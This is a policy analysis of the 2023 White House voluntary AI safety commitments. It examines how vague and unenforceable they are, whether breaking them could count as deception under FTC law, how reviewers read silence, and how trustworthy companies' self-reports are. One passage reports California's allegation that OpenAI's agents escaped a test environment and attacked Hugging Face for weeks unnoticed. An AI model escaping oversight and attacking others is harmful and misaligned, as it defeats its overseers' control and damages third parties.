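A promise can be vague, unenforced or both, and these problems need different remedies. Abbott and colleagues provide a way to separate them. They grade agreements on three dimensions:

- Obligation: how far a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision: how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires.
- Delegation: how far the parties have given someone else authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

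Rules differ in how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate, and each of these can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is binding but imprecise. It bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade" without listing them, and it works because courts and agencies have the authority to decide what counts. Their decisions have made its meaning clearer over time. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

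Abbott and colleagues wrote about states, but their scheme fits the White House commitments quite well. Obligation is low for all eight, because the companies volunteered and the text creates no legal duty. Delegation is absent, and only precision varies much. The rule on access to weights resembles the Helsinki accord, though it may be somewhat more precise, while "advancing privacy" is low on all three dimensions.

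A monitor alone would not have made it possible to judge compliance with every commitment. An inspector could apply the rule on access to model weights at once by checking who had the weights and why. For "advancing privacy", the inspector would first have to decide what counts as advancing it, and the companies would have to accept that decision. More precise wording alone would not have been enough either. Even if the White House had defined "robust" in detail, outsiders could not have seen the companies' insider-threat programmes to check them against the definition.

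Vague wording does most harm when nobody has authority to interpret it. Abbott and colleagues compare a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, with a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving. With a standard, somebody has to decide afterwards whether particular conduct was acceptable. National legal systems have courts to do that, but such bodies are rarer between states, so the parties an imprecise norm governs usually interpret it themselves. That gives them an opportunity for "deliberate self-interested interpretation". The AI companies are in the same position when they decide which contacts are appropriate, which results are responsible to publish and which tests are relevant.

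Abbott and colleagues consider some treaty provisions so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them. Most of the seventh commitment probably belongs in this group. Wording such as "as appropriate" does not, because a company could still clearly fail to meet it in extreme cases. A company that refused all contact with governments, researchers and civil society for three years could not seriously claim to have engaged closely with them as appropriate.

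But precise wording is not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally drive at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour slower than usual. A precise limit of 55 would slow them down less than the vague instruction does. Similarly, a conscientious developer might test more thoroughly under the word "robust" than under a rule requiring 100 hours of red-teaming, because it could stop once it reached 100 hours.

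### The case for flexible wording

The best argument for the hedges is that nobody in 2023 knew how to test these models properly. The White House acknowledged this in the first commitment, calling safety evaluations "an open area of scientific inquiry". A required list of tests might have been out of date within a year, and companies might have kept running those tests because they had promised to. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the wording, accept that voluntary measures have the advantage of letting companies try different approaches and aim at something other than reducing their legal risk.

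Some flexibility was also needed because the signatories differed, and the White House recognised at the start of the September text that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. A duty detailed enough to be demanding for OpenAI might have made no sense for Palantir or Salesforce. Security also justifies flexibility, at least about publication, because a full public account of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone planning to steal them.

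Flexible wording also makes agreement quicker. The seven first-round companies were competitors with different policies, most obviously on open release. Meta let people download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to do so. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the commitments include no shared position on how to decide whether to release a model openly. They also noticed that the text doesn't specify how red-teaming results should affect a release, for instance whether senior staff must see them before approving it. The companies might have argued about these points for months. Abbott and colleagues report that vague treaty language is generally a deliberate choice of this kind, not bad drafting.

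Critics explained the agreement less charitably, saying the companies had promised what they were already doing. A 2023 note by the law firm Slaughter and May reported this scepticism. The companies already red-teamed their models before release. If the critics were right, the vague wording did little to secure agreement, because the companies had little reason to object to the commitments.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but neither justifies leaving out what would count as proof of compliance. A pledge can specify the proof, as Wang and colleagues recommend, without fixing a method. The first commitment could have left every choice about testing to the company and still required each report to state who tested the model, for how long, on which of the five subjects, and why the company left any out. The second could have kept "as appropriate" and called for a yearly list of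 the bodies each company had worked with. Wang and colleagues also suggest a public report six months after signing on what the company had done under each commitment.

The researchers' own scoring gives some idea of how hard it is to judge compliance without the missing criteria. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of 480 yes-or-no answers, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The scorers disagreed on the other 117 answers even though they were judging public documents, working on the same project and refining their criteria as they went. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments, and some of it to differences in how much detail the companies had published.

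The argument for requiring evidence is weakest on security, where publishing the evidence may itself be dangerous. But a company could let an independent auditor check its access records and publish only the conclusion. Companies might also do only what was needed to produce the required evidence, but the existing text lets them do even less and call it compliance. No one can know whether all seven companies would have signed a stricter version in July 2023, though a duty to explain what they had done would surely have been easier to accept than a duty to reach a fixed result.

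### Could a broken promise be illegal deception?

The commitments have no enforcer of their own, but American consumer law might provide one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive conduct in business. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the law firm Reed Smith's summary of a proposal the agency published in July 2026, defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to affect the consumer's decision.

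Soon after the first signing, another law firm, Kelley Drye, argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the commitments could meet this test. The article acknowledges that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave wiggle room, but describes at least some of the promises as actionable immediately, including those on testing and on reporting capabilities and limitations. Senior people from the companies affirmed the commitments publicly at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already pursued companies for breaking voluntary promises, bringing numerous cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, which set conditions for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States.

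Those precedents are less helpful than they seem. The FTC could check whether a firm had met the requirements of a data programme, but no comparable requirements define "robust" or "significant attention".

A broad promise may also count as puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on as fact. If a café advertises the best coffee in the world, that is puffery, but its claim to use organic beans is one that someone can prove false. American law generally does not treat puffery as deceptive. The promises of "advancing privacy" and helping to meet "society's greatest challenges" probably count as puffery. The promises to limit access to weights and to publish a report for every significant new release in scope do not, though a company could still dispute what "significant" means. Much of the first commitment falls in between.

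Kelley Drye's answer to the wiggle room is that the FTC considers the net impression a statement gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". This could help the agency considerably, because someone who heard that seven companies had promised the president to test their models would probably not imagine an exception for models below the industry frontier. The companies' own publicity could also count against them. OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as "specific and concrete practices", which would make it awkward for OpenAI to defend them later as puffery.

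The commitments give no one authority to interpret their broad terms, but the net-impression approach in effect gives that authority to the FTC and the courts, which can decide what the similarly broad term "deceptive" covers. They could not enforce every commitment this way. The FTC would still need to show that the promise was material, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer stores model weights, though a business that buys access to a model might care more. The FTC would also need a definite claim to compare with the facts. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the July 2026 proposal, examined the representations of major AI providers and concluded that the agency may lack a viable basis for enforcement. That proposal concerned companies that distort their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, so the objection does not apply directly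 to safety pledges, but the FTC would need a definite claim in either case.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the 2023 commitments. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency warned companies selling access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That wording could include a promise made at the White House, but the warning was about customers' data. The agency's examples were cases against the health companies GoodRx and BetterHelp, which had allegedly disclosed personal information after promising to keep it confidential. A promise of confidentiality is much more definite than most of the eight commitments. When the FTC announced its 2026 proposal, it also mentioned AI companies' explicit and implicit claims about how effective and suitable their systems are.

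On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation into alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and privacy policy content. Neither report connects the investigation to the 2023 commitments. Still, a deception case would need this combination of documents, because it would let the agency compare what the companies told the public with what they did, which no outside reviewer of the commitments has had the power to do.

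States have very similar laws, as Kelley Drye pointed out in 2023, and some have moved faster. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They accuse it of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. California sued on 16 November over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

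The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with "constant oversight", yet ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had got out. The state has not yet proved this. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replies that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. A court can test an assurance of constant oversight, because a few unwatched weeks would make it false. It is hard to think of a fact that would show a company had broken a promise to "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research.

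## Does a lack of public evidence show that a promise was broken?

Reviewers of the commitments often looked for evidence that a company followed a practice and found none. How much this should count against the company depends on what it promised and on how often companies that follow the practice publicise it.

### What the company promised

In the sixth commitment, companies promised to publish reports. If a company releases a model in scope and never publishes a report on it, the company has broken the promise, even if it wrote one. Outsiders can therefore judge this promise without knowing what the company did internally. For example, everyone agreed that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and the only argument was about whether it had to publish one.

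Gaps within a published report are harder to judge, but the exception for dangerous-capability results doesn't cover a model's ordinary limitations. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, their highest-scoring company, no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. Those two zeros are much stronger evidence of a breach than a zero for an unseen internal practice, although OpenAI may have written something on these subjects that the reviewers considered inadequate.

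Some practices, most clearly bug bounties, normally leave public traces even though nobody promised to publish anything. Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on the bounty commitment, since companies have a natural incentive to advertise their bounties. Silence about a bounty is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, though not proof. Some companies run invitation-only programmes, and others may have a general programme without making clear whether it covers AI. Salesforce counted its bounty programme towards the White House pledge, but the reviewers withheld the point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. The programme may have excluded them, or Salesforce may have just omitted to mention that they were covered.

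Other practices, such as guarding model weights, watching for insider threats and exchanging warnings with governments, are normally confidential. Wang and colleagues note that a company may not have the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government or another company. A careful company and a negligent one can look the same from outside, so a lack of disclosure is weak evidence of whether a company kept its promise.

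Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators, seven of which measure whether a company reports something. All seven come from the sixth commitment. The other 23 mainly measure conduct, so a reviewer who finds no public evidence still has to infer what the company did.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how strongly a lack of public evidence can suggest a broken promise. Suppose 1,000 companies have promised to adopt a practice and 700 have adopted it. Before anyone looks for evidence, each company has a 70% chance of having complied. Suppose also that the 300 non-compliers publish nothing about the practice. These figures are not estimates for the real signatories.

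If 30% of the 700 compliers would publish evidence, 210 companies do so. The other 490 compliers are silent, as are the 300 non-compliers. A silent company therefore has a 490 in 790 chance of complying, or about 62%. The chance for any company was 70% to begin with, so the reviewer has learned very little from the silence.

If 95% of the 700 companies that complied would publish evidence, only 35 of them are silent. Those 35 are among 335 silent companies in total, so the chance that a silent company complied is about 10%.

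If p is the starting chance of compliance and d is the share of compliers who would publish evidence, the chance that a company complied, given that it published nothing, is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). Silence leaves the chance unchanged when d is zero and reduces it to zero when d is 100%. For a promise to publish, d is 100%, because a company cannot keep the promise without publishing.

The starting chance matters too, and reviewers may reasonably disagree about it.

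| Chance of compliance before the search | After silence, if 30% of compliers would publish | After silence, if 95% of compliers would publish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 5% |
| 70% | 62% | 10% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% |

If a practice is usually confidential, a lack of public evidence will only slightly change reviewers' opinions of whether a company complies, whether or not they trust the company. If the practice is usually public, the lack of evidence should make all of them much more doubtful, although a reviewer who trusts the company may still think there is a fair chance that it complies.

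Assuming that non-compliant companies publish nothing often exaggerates how strongly silence suggests a broken promise. A company that falls short may still publish a reassuring statement. If non-compliant companies published convincing material as often as compliant ones, silence would not be evidence either way.

Nobody knows the value of d for most of the commitments. It is probably high for bug bounties and low for insider-threat programmes, but a reviewer who gives both a zero in effect treats them alike.

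### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no relevant company documents or only insufficient ones. They acknowledge that a company may therefore comply and still score zero.

Wang and colleagues defend judging the companies by their disclosures because the commitments were public and high-profile, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also consider this approach fairer because each company controls its own score through what it chooses to publish. They accept that security can be a good reason for silence but think most companies could say more without harming their finances, reputation or security. On weight security, for instance, at least one company earned the point for each indicator, which suggests that others could safely disclose as much. They are less sympathetic to silence about research on problems such as climate change, where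 a company has little to protect except its commercial interests.

This is a good argument that the companies should publish more, but it doesn't show whether a company that published nothing kept its promises. One stated aim of the commitments was to earn the public's trust, and it is fair to expect a company that wants credit for a public promise to publish evidence that it kept it.

The obvious objection is that readers will mistake the scores for the share of promises kept. The average company scored about 53%, and someone who sees that number under the title *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* will probably conclude that the companies broke nearly half their promises. A headline writer has little room to explain otherwise. The study's wording sometimes encourages this reading. Wang and colleagues describe "systemically poor performance" on weight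 security in the abstract, although in their recommendations they call the companies' actions "highly uncertain" on the public evidence.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the weight-security result as eleven companies having "made no information public". That is stronger than what a zero means, since a company could have published something too vague to earn a point. Two of the Index's researchers also worked on the study that produced the scores, so a journalist in a hurry is unlikely to describe the result more carefully.

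Wang and colleagues would probably answer that they explain what a zero means, that they describe their subject as "publicly disclosed behavior", and that any company unhappy with its score can raise it by publishing. They could add that treating silence as neutral would reward the most secretive companies. This last point is serious, because a company that lost nothing by staying silent would have less reason to publish anything that might embarrass it.

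Still, they could have kept that incentive and avoided the confusion by describing the score as the share of indicators with adequate public evidence. A third possible score would also have helped. With only ones and zeros, a company that demonstrably ignored a promise gets the same zero as one that kept it without publishing evidence.

### What companies disclose when someone asks

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much can go undisclosed. Researchers at Stanford University lead this recurring assessment of what developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers score each developer's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the source of its training data to the rules for its users. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the index's first edition.

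| Edition | Developers | Source of information | Indicators | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' search of public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by the developers | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven developers; searches by researchers and an AI agent for six | 100, of which nine unchanged | 41 |

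The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index are the most useful comparison, because the researchers kept the same indicators and the same standard for awarding a point. The main change was that they asked developers for information instead of searching for it themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, which added 14.2 points to the average developer's score.

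Without the new information, the mean score in May 2024 would have been about 44. The average developer would therefore have scored zero on about 56 indicators, but it earned points on about 14 of those, a quarter, once the researchers asked. That is a large share to reverse in a few months, especially since some developers admitted they had more information that they didn't want to share.

Some of the information was ordinary. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. Several developers explained that they had said nothing about the workers who label and write training data because they didn't use outside workers. Before that explanation, a critic might have suspected them of hiding low wages.

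Asking a company can also confirm that something is missing. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting AI-generated content. It said that it had withdrawn a tool for recognising AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and that "our commitments are around audio / visual content for now". If OpenAI meant the White House pledge, it was right that the pledge covers only sound and images. The lack of public evidence did reflect a real gap, since OpenAI could not detect text written by GPT-4, but that gap did not break the pledge.

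The figure of a quarter doesn't transfer directly to the White House commitments. The subjects are different, and only 14 of the 19 developers the researchers approached agreed to take part. Cohere and Inflection, both signatories of the commitments, declined. The developers that took part probably had more to show than those that declined. Some of the new material also didn't exist before the exercise. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs first released a model card for its model during the process, so it had no such card to disclose earlier. Overall scores also rose for reasons other than new disclosures. The mean for the eight developers in both editions rose by 19 points, but AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI gained one.

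The developers' reasons for staying silent are perhaps more useful than the averages. Bommasani and colleagues found that some withheld information, citing legal exposure or trade secrets, while others didn't have it and would have found it expensive to produce. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing anything. Sometimes another company held the information, such as a computing provider that knew how much energy the training had used.

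If a company publishes no results from testing its model for racial bias, it may have run the test and kept the results private, or it may never have run the test. The second is a much more serious problem for the promise. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the lack of published results, but they may be able to find out by asking the company directly.

### The 2025 edition

The mean fell to 41 in the most recent edition that this comparison covers, but the scoring criteria had also changed, so the drop alone does not show that developers had become more secretive. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators and altered 36 others, often to make them stricter. A developer could once earn a point for clearly describing what its model can do. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development to earn the equivalent point.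 A company that published the same text as before could therefore lose the point.

The number of developers that cooperated also fell. The researchers contacted 23 and received reports from seven, half as many as the year before, and wrote reports for six others. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Stability AI didn't reply, so six of the sixteen White House signatories did not use this opportunity to explain their practices. One of the companies that declined, which the researchers don't name, said its team was too busy. That is a plausible reason for not taking part, and it isn't evidence of what the company does.

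Some developers became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but did not do so for its newer model in 2025. A company that has worked out these figures once can presumably do it again, so AI21 most likely chose to publish less. Other developers disclosed more on particular subjects, including the security of model weights, on which eight of the thirteen developers now earned a point.

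### When silence is the failure

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers on their transparency and is meant to encourage them to share more. Because it measures disclosure, it can treat silence as failure. A developer may pay its data workers well, but if it doesn't disclose their wages, the researchers can give it a zero for wage transparency without inferring anything about what it pays.

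The rule can even favour a frank admission over a good but undisclosed practice. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues gave points to developers that said explicitly that they did not share information on a subject. In 2025, a developer that lacked a figure could earn the point by acknowledging this and naming the company that held it. This makes sense for an index of openness, but it would be odd in a test of whether a company had kept a promise, because a company that pledged to run an insider-threat programme doesn't fulfil the pledge by disclosing that it has none.

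When Wang and colleagues adapted the method to the White House commitments, they kept the rule that a developer gets no credit without public evidence. The rule fits their seven indicators on public reporting as well as it fits the index. It needs a separate justification for the other 23 indicators, and the one they give is that companies ought to show how they keep public promises.

### Errors of searching

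A reviewer can also find no evidence because the search missed it. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents but acknowledge that their collection is incomplete. Companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep, and many don't properly summarise what they have done to meet their commitments.

Deleted documents can make it hard to judge whether a company kept a promise to publish. If a company released a report with its model and took it down a year later, it kept the promise at the time, but a reviewer who searches after the deletion may record a breach. Web archives can help, but only if the reviewer knows what to look for.

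Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with Perplexity, an AI search service. For each company and indicator, they searched for anything the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit, and requested links. They checked each linked document themselves, which let them catch sources that Perplexity had misread or invented, but not documents it never returned.

The date limit is understandable because the companies signed in 2023 or later, but a company can keep a promise by continuing something it already does. The fourth commitment expressly allows companies to add AI systems to an existing bounty programme. A 2021 page describing a security practice that was still in use would be relevant evidence, but the automated search was designed to exclude it. The manual search may have found such pages anyway.

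Wan and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much careful searchers miss. For the six developers that submitted no report, the researchers searched public documents, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 separately searched the same kinds of source. The researchers then compared the results for each of the 100 indicators. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight.

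The researchers were experts who spent weeks looking for answers to questions they had written themselves, and they still overlooked something on about one indicator in eight. Not every missed document would have changed a score. The agent helped most with subjects such as how developers distribute their models and monitor their use, where evidence tends to be scattered over many pages. The researchers were better than the agent at finding facts in a few long technical documents. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so a person still had to check its findings.

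Suppose a search of the invented companies misses one in five of the compliers that have published evidence. If 30% of compliers publish, the chance that an apparently silent company complies rises only from 62% to 64%. If 95% publish, it rises from 10% to 36%, because many of the apparently silent companies have in fact published. Search errors therefore matter most where silence would otherwise be the best evidence of a broken promise. A reviewer who wants to accuse a company of having no bug bounty should search harder than one who merely notes that it hasn't described its access controls.

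The simplest safeguard is to show a company its zero scores before publishing them. Wan and colleagues did this with all thirteen developers in 2025, including those that had refused to write a report. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of that increase came from new disclosures and some from evidence the researchers had missed or misunderstood. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar step in their review of the White House commitments. If a company sees a specific zero and still offers no evidence, that is a better sign of a broken promise than an empty search, at least when the company has no good reason for secrecy, because a company that had complied could easily reply.

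## How far can the companies' own accounts be relied on?

Wang and colleagues list eight of the sixteen signatories as having published material about the commitments or otherwise discussed how they were meeting them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Journalists and researchers got further answers by asking the companies. All of these are self-reports, meaning a company's own statements of how it has met a commitment, and some give a reader much more to check than others.

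### Four grades of evidence

The weakest self-report is a bare assertion. Miller reports that in November 2024 Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, told MLex that his company was continuing its work on testing and research "with forethought and integrity". A reader can verify only that White said this. Even a long, detailed account is a bare assertion if the company points to no document that supports it.

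A published policy is somewhat better evidence. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anyone can read the rules, compare versions and complain if Anthropic openly breaks a rule. But outsiders learn only what the staff are supposed to do.

A dated document that comes out of the practice itself, such as a system card or the terms of a bug bounty, is even better evidence. The date fixes when the company made its claim. Critics could show that Google released its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model because both had dates. An outsider can also test bounty terms by submitting a flaw and seeing whether the company pays.

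The best evidence is confirmation by someone the company does not control. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models for risks. The institute's parent agency announced the agreements, so we don't have to rely on the companies' accounts to know they exist. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with government.

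But when a company says an outsider tested its model, we have only the company's word until the outsider confirms it. Anthropic told MLex that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic's claim deserves more trust than White's statement, mainly because a government body could have contradicted it.

An outside check may also cover less than the company promised. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certifier assessed Anthropic's management system against that standard, not against the White House commitments.

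### What companies said when asked

According to Wang and colleagues, six of the companies answered MIT Technology Review's questions in July 2024, and the magazine found evidence of steps on red-teaming and watermarking and of investment in safety research. It found less evidence of information sharing, public reporting, and help for outsiders who report flaws. These findings rest on the companies' brief replies and comments from outside researchers, so they may partly reflect which subjects the companies found easiest to talk about.

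Miller got details from the same six companies four months later. All of them claimed to test new systems before release, internally and externally. Some of the details were irrelevant. Meta, for example, mentioned Llama Guard 3 and CyberSecEval 3, tools that help other developers make their systems safer, but it had promised to test its own models. Miller also noticed that no company used the word "audit".

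In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories to list the specific actions they had taken, under each numbered commitment if possible, with links to public evidence. It requested answers by 16 January 2025 for a report due that February.

In Amazon's reply of 28 January, Schrantz (2025) described extensive in-house testing of the new Nova models, membership of several industry bodies, and invisible watermarks in Nova's images and video. Amazon did not follow the numbering of the commitments, and began instead with eight "dimensions" of responsible AI, which are its own categories and not the eight commitments. On security, Amazon explained how it encrypts customers' data, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an answer, but it did not mention who can reach its own unreleased model weights, the subject of the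 third commitment. It also included no reports on its models' limitations.

The Brennan Center posted Schrantz's email together with replies from other companies. Google did follow the numbering, but it put some loosely related items under the headings. Under information sharing, for instance, it counted its signature on another set of voluntary commitments, made in Seoul in 2024. Google's description of the experts who support its security work is almost word for word what it had told MLex seven weeks earlier, so the two statements count as a single piece of evidence.

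Microsoft first suggested a call to discuss "what could be appropriate to provide". It then sent a long account of its work under a separate agreement on elections but did not address the White House commitments.

The table takes one claim from each of seven companies, as they made it to MLex or the Brennan Center.

| Company | Claim | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
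| Microsoft | Since late 2023 it has automatically attached provenance data to images made with DALL-E 3 | Whether a new image carries the data | Whether every image since 2023 has carried it |
| Amazon | It builds tamper-resistant watermarks into Nova's images and video | Whether still images also carry the provenance data Amazon says it adds | How the watermark works |
| Anthropic | The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch | Whether the institute confirms it | Whether the results affected the release |
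| OpenAI | A separate team tests models for dangerous misuse | Any results that OpenAI publishes | How much time and authority the team has |
| Google | Experts in security and reliability support the protection of its models | Very little | Who can reach the weights |
| Palantir | Its bug bounty covers all its infrastructure and software | The terms, if Palantir publishes them | How it handles reports about AI |
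| Inflection | It encrypts its weights and does extra background checks on the staff who handle them | Nothing | Whether any of this is true |

Companies' accounts of their watermarks and provenance data are the easiest to check because a user can examine the product without the company's help. Outsiders have only the company's word on weight security, even when the answer is quite specific, as Inflection's is.

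In November, White had listed external red-teaming among the things Inflection was continuing to work on. In January, the company told the Brennan Center that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models, which suggests that it had little or no external testing in place. Both statements can be true if "work on" includes considering whether and how to do something, but a reader who saw only the first would probably have overestimated how much external testing Inflection was doing.

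### Two claims the reviewers rejected

A company can cite genuine evidence that is about something other than the commitment it claims to have met. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of the companies' claims to have met a commitment, and they describe two of these cases, one from Meta and one from Salesforce.

Meta claimed to have fulfilled the second commitment, on sharing information with companies and governments, by publishing material about what its models can and cannot do. The reviewers counted this as public reporting but not as information sharing, which they required to go beyond public disclosure.

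There is a case for Meta's reading. Governments and competitors can read public documents, and the headline promise does not require the information to be confidential. Publication also reaches university researchers and small firms that do not belong to industry forums. Publishing is the natural way to share for a company that lets people download some of its best models.

If publication is enough to meet the second commitment, as Meta's reading implies, then a company that publishes the reports required by the sixth has also met the second, which adds almost nothing. The subjects listed in the second commitment also suggest private exchanges. They include attempts to get round safeguards, and a company that discovers a new way to do this should probably warn its competitors before making it public. The reviewers' reading is better, though Meta's has some merit. The disagreement made little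 difference to the score, because Meta earned three of the four points for information sharing on other grounds and missed only the one for sharing with government.

Salesforce did not specify that its bug bounty covered its AI systems, and the bounty was intended to prevent "AI-powered cyber threats". That phrase most naturally describes criminals who use AI to attack software, whereas the fourth commitment concerns flaws in the company's own AI systems. One programme could serve both purposes, but the reviewers would not assume that this one did.

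Salesforce's best defence is that the headline of the fourth commitment, on encouraging outsiders to report "issues and vulnerabilities", does not mention AI. But the paragraph below it does mention AI, and a company cannot reasonably rely on the headline and ignore the details. Salesforce could settle its dispute by adding a sentence to its bounty terms, whereas no further document from Meta would settle Meta's, because the two sides there disagree about what sharing means.

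Palantir's case is harder to judge. It told the Brennan Center that its bounty programme, which it started in 2019 and expanded in 2020, covers the full range of its infrastructure and software. Palantir sells AI software, so this seems to include its AI systems. Yet Wang and colleagues gave it zero on the bounty commitment, the same as Salesforce, whose claim is weaker. They may have missed the programme because their automated search looked for actions from 2023 onward, or they may have wanted Palantir to mention AI explicitly.

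### What Ben Buchanan could know

White House adviser Ben Buchanan said in September 2024 that the signatories had kept their promise to publish model cards. He was not speaking for a company, so his remark might seem to be the outside confirmation that most self-reports lack.

His evidence was the cards themselves. He said they showed the companies' testing and how their systems performed on various tasks, often including how much the systems make things up. In the remarks Miller quotes, he did not count the releases, name the companies or mention any exceptions.

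Buchanan could have known things that the public did not. He called the agreements a much-needed source of information about the industry, and companies may well have briefed him privately. He could then perhaps have said whether a card described the tests accurately or left out a bad result, but he made no claim about either. He had little advantage over the public in judging the claim he did make.

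He was also not neutral. His own administration had negotiated the commitments, and he had an obvious interest in presenting them as a success.

Wang and colleagues' scores, based on documents available by the end of 2024, only partly support Buchanan. Every company earned the point for reporting capabilities, but the average score across all seven indicators on public reporting was 64%, and Apple, which had signed only that summer, met one of the seven. The reviewers looked at each company's flagship model, so their scores cannot show whether every major release came with a card. Buchanan was probably right that the leading developers usually published something. If he meant that they published everything the sixth commitment asks for, he was too generous. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 arose in spring 2025, so they do not count against him.

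### Anthropic's page

In November 2024 Anthropic published a web page about its voluntary commitments. In *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, Swift (2024) reported that the page covered 72 promises from the previous sixteen months, made under the White House agreement and others. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for listing every commitment it had made and matching each with what it had done. They also liked how the page handled overlaps, such as promises to test models, which appear in several agreements. They added that such a page does not prove that Anthropic met any particular standard.

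By early March 2025, the 2023 commitments had disappeared from the page on Anthropic's website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that Anthropic apparently gave no notice, and that a separate set of White House commitments on sexual images was still there. President Donald Trump had by then revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so it was easy to suspect that Anthropic was dropping its promises too.

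People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying of the removal that "this isn't a change in substance" and that Anthropic was working on a fix. He also said that Anthropic continued to follow the commitments. The article takes him to mean that the removal was unintentional, though he does not quite say that in the words quoted.

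Clark's assurance about what Anthropic was doing came without evidence, but it was also a new public promise, made when the company could have abandoned the old one with little political damage. Anthropic did put the commitments back on its web page, and an archived version from August 2025 lists them fourth among eight agreements. The episode is very weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct, since a company can delete a promise from a web page and still keep it.

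The page is now less useful for checking the White House commitments than the reviewers' praise suggests. Anthropic updated it on 23 July 2026. It groups the company's actions by theme and, under most themes, names the agreements they relate to. None of these labels mentions the 2023 commitments, so readers have to match the actions to those commitments themselves. For example, Anthropic links its system cards to an international code of conduct and two agreements made in Seoul, but not to the White House promise to publish this kind of report.

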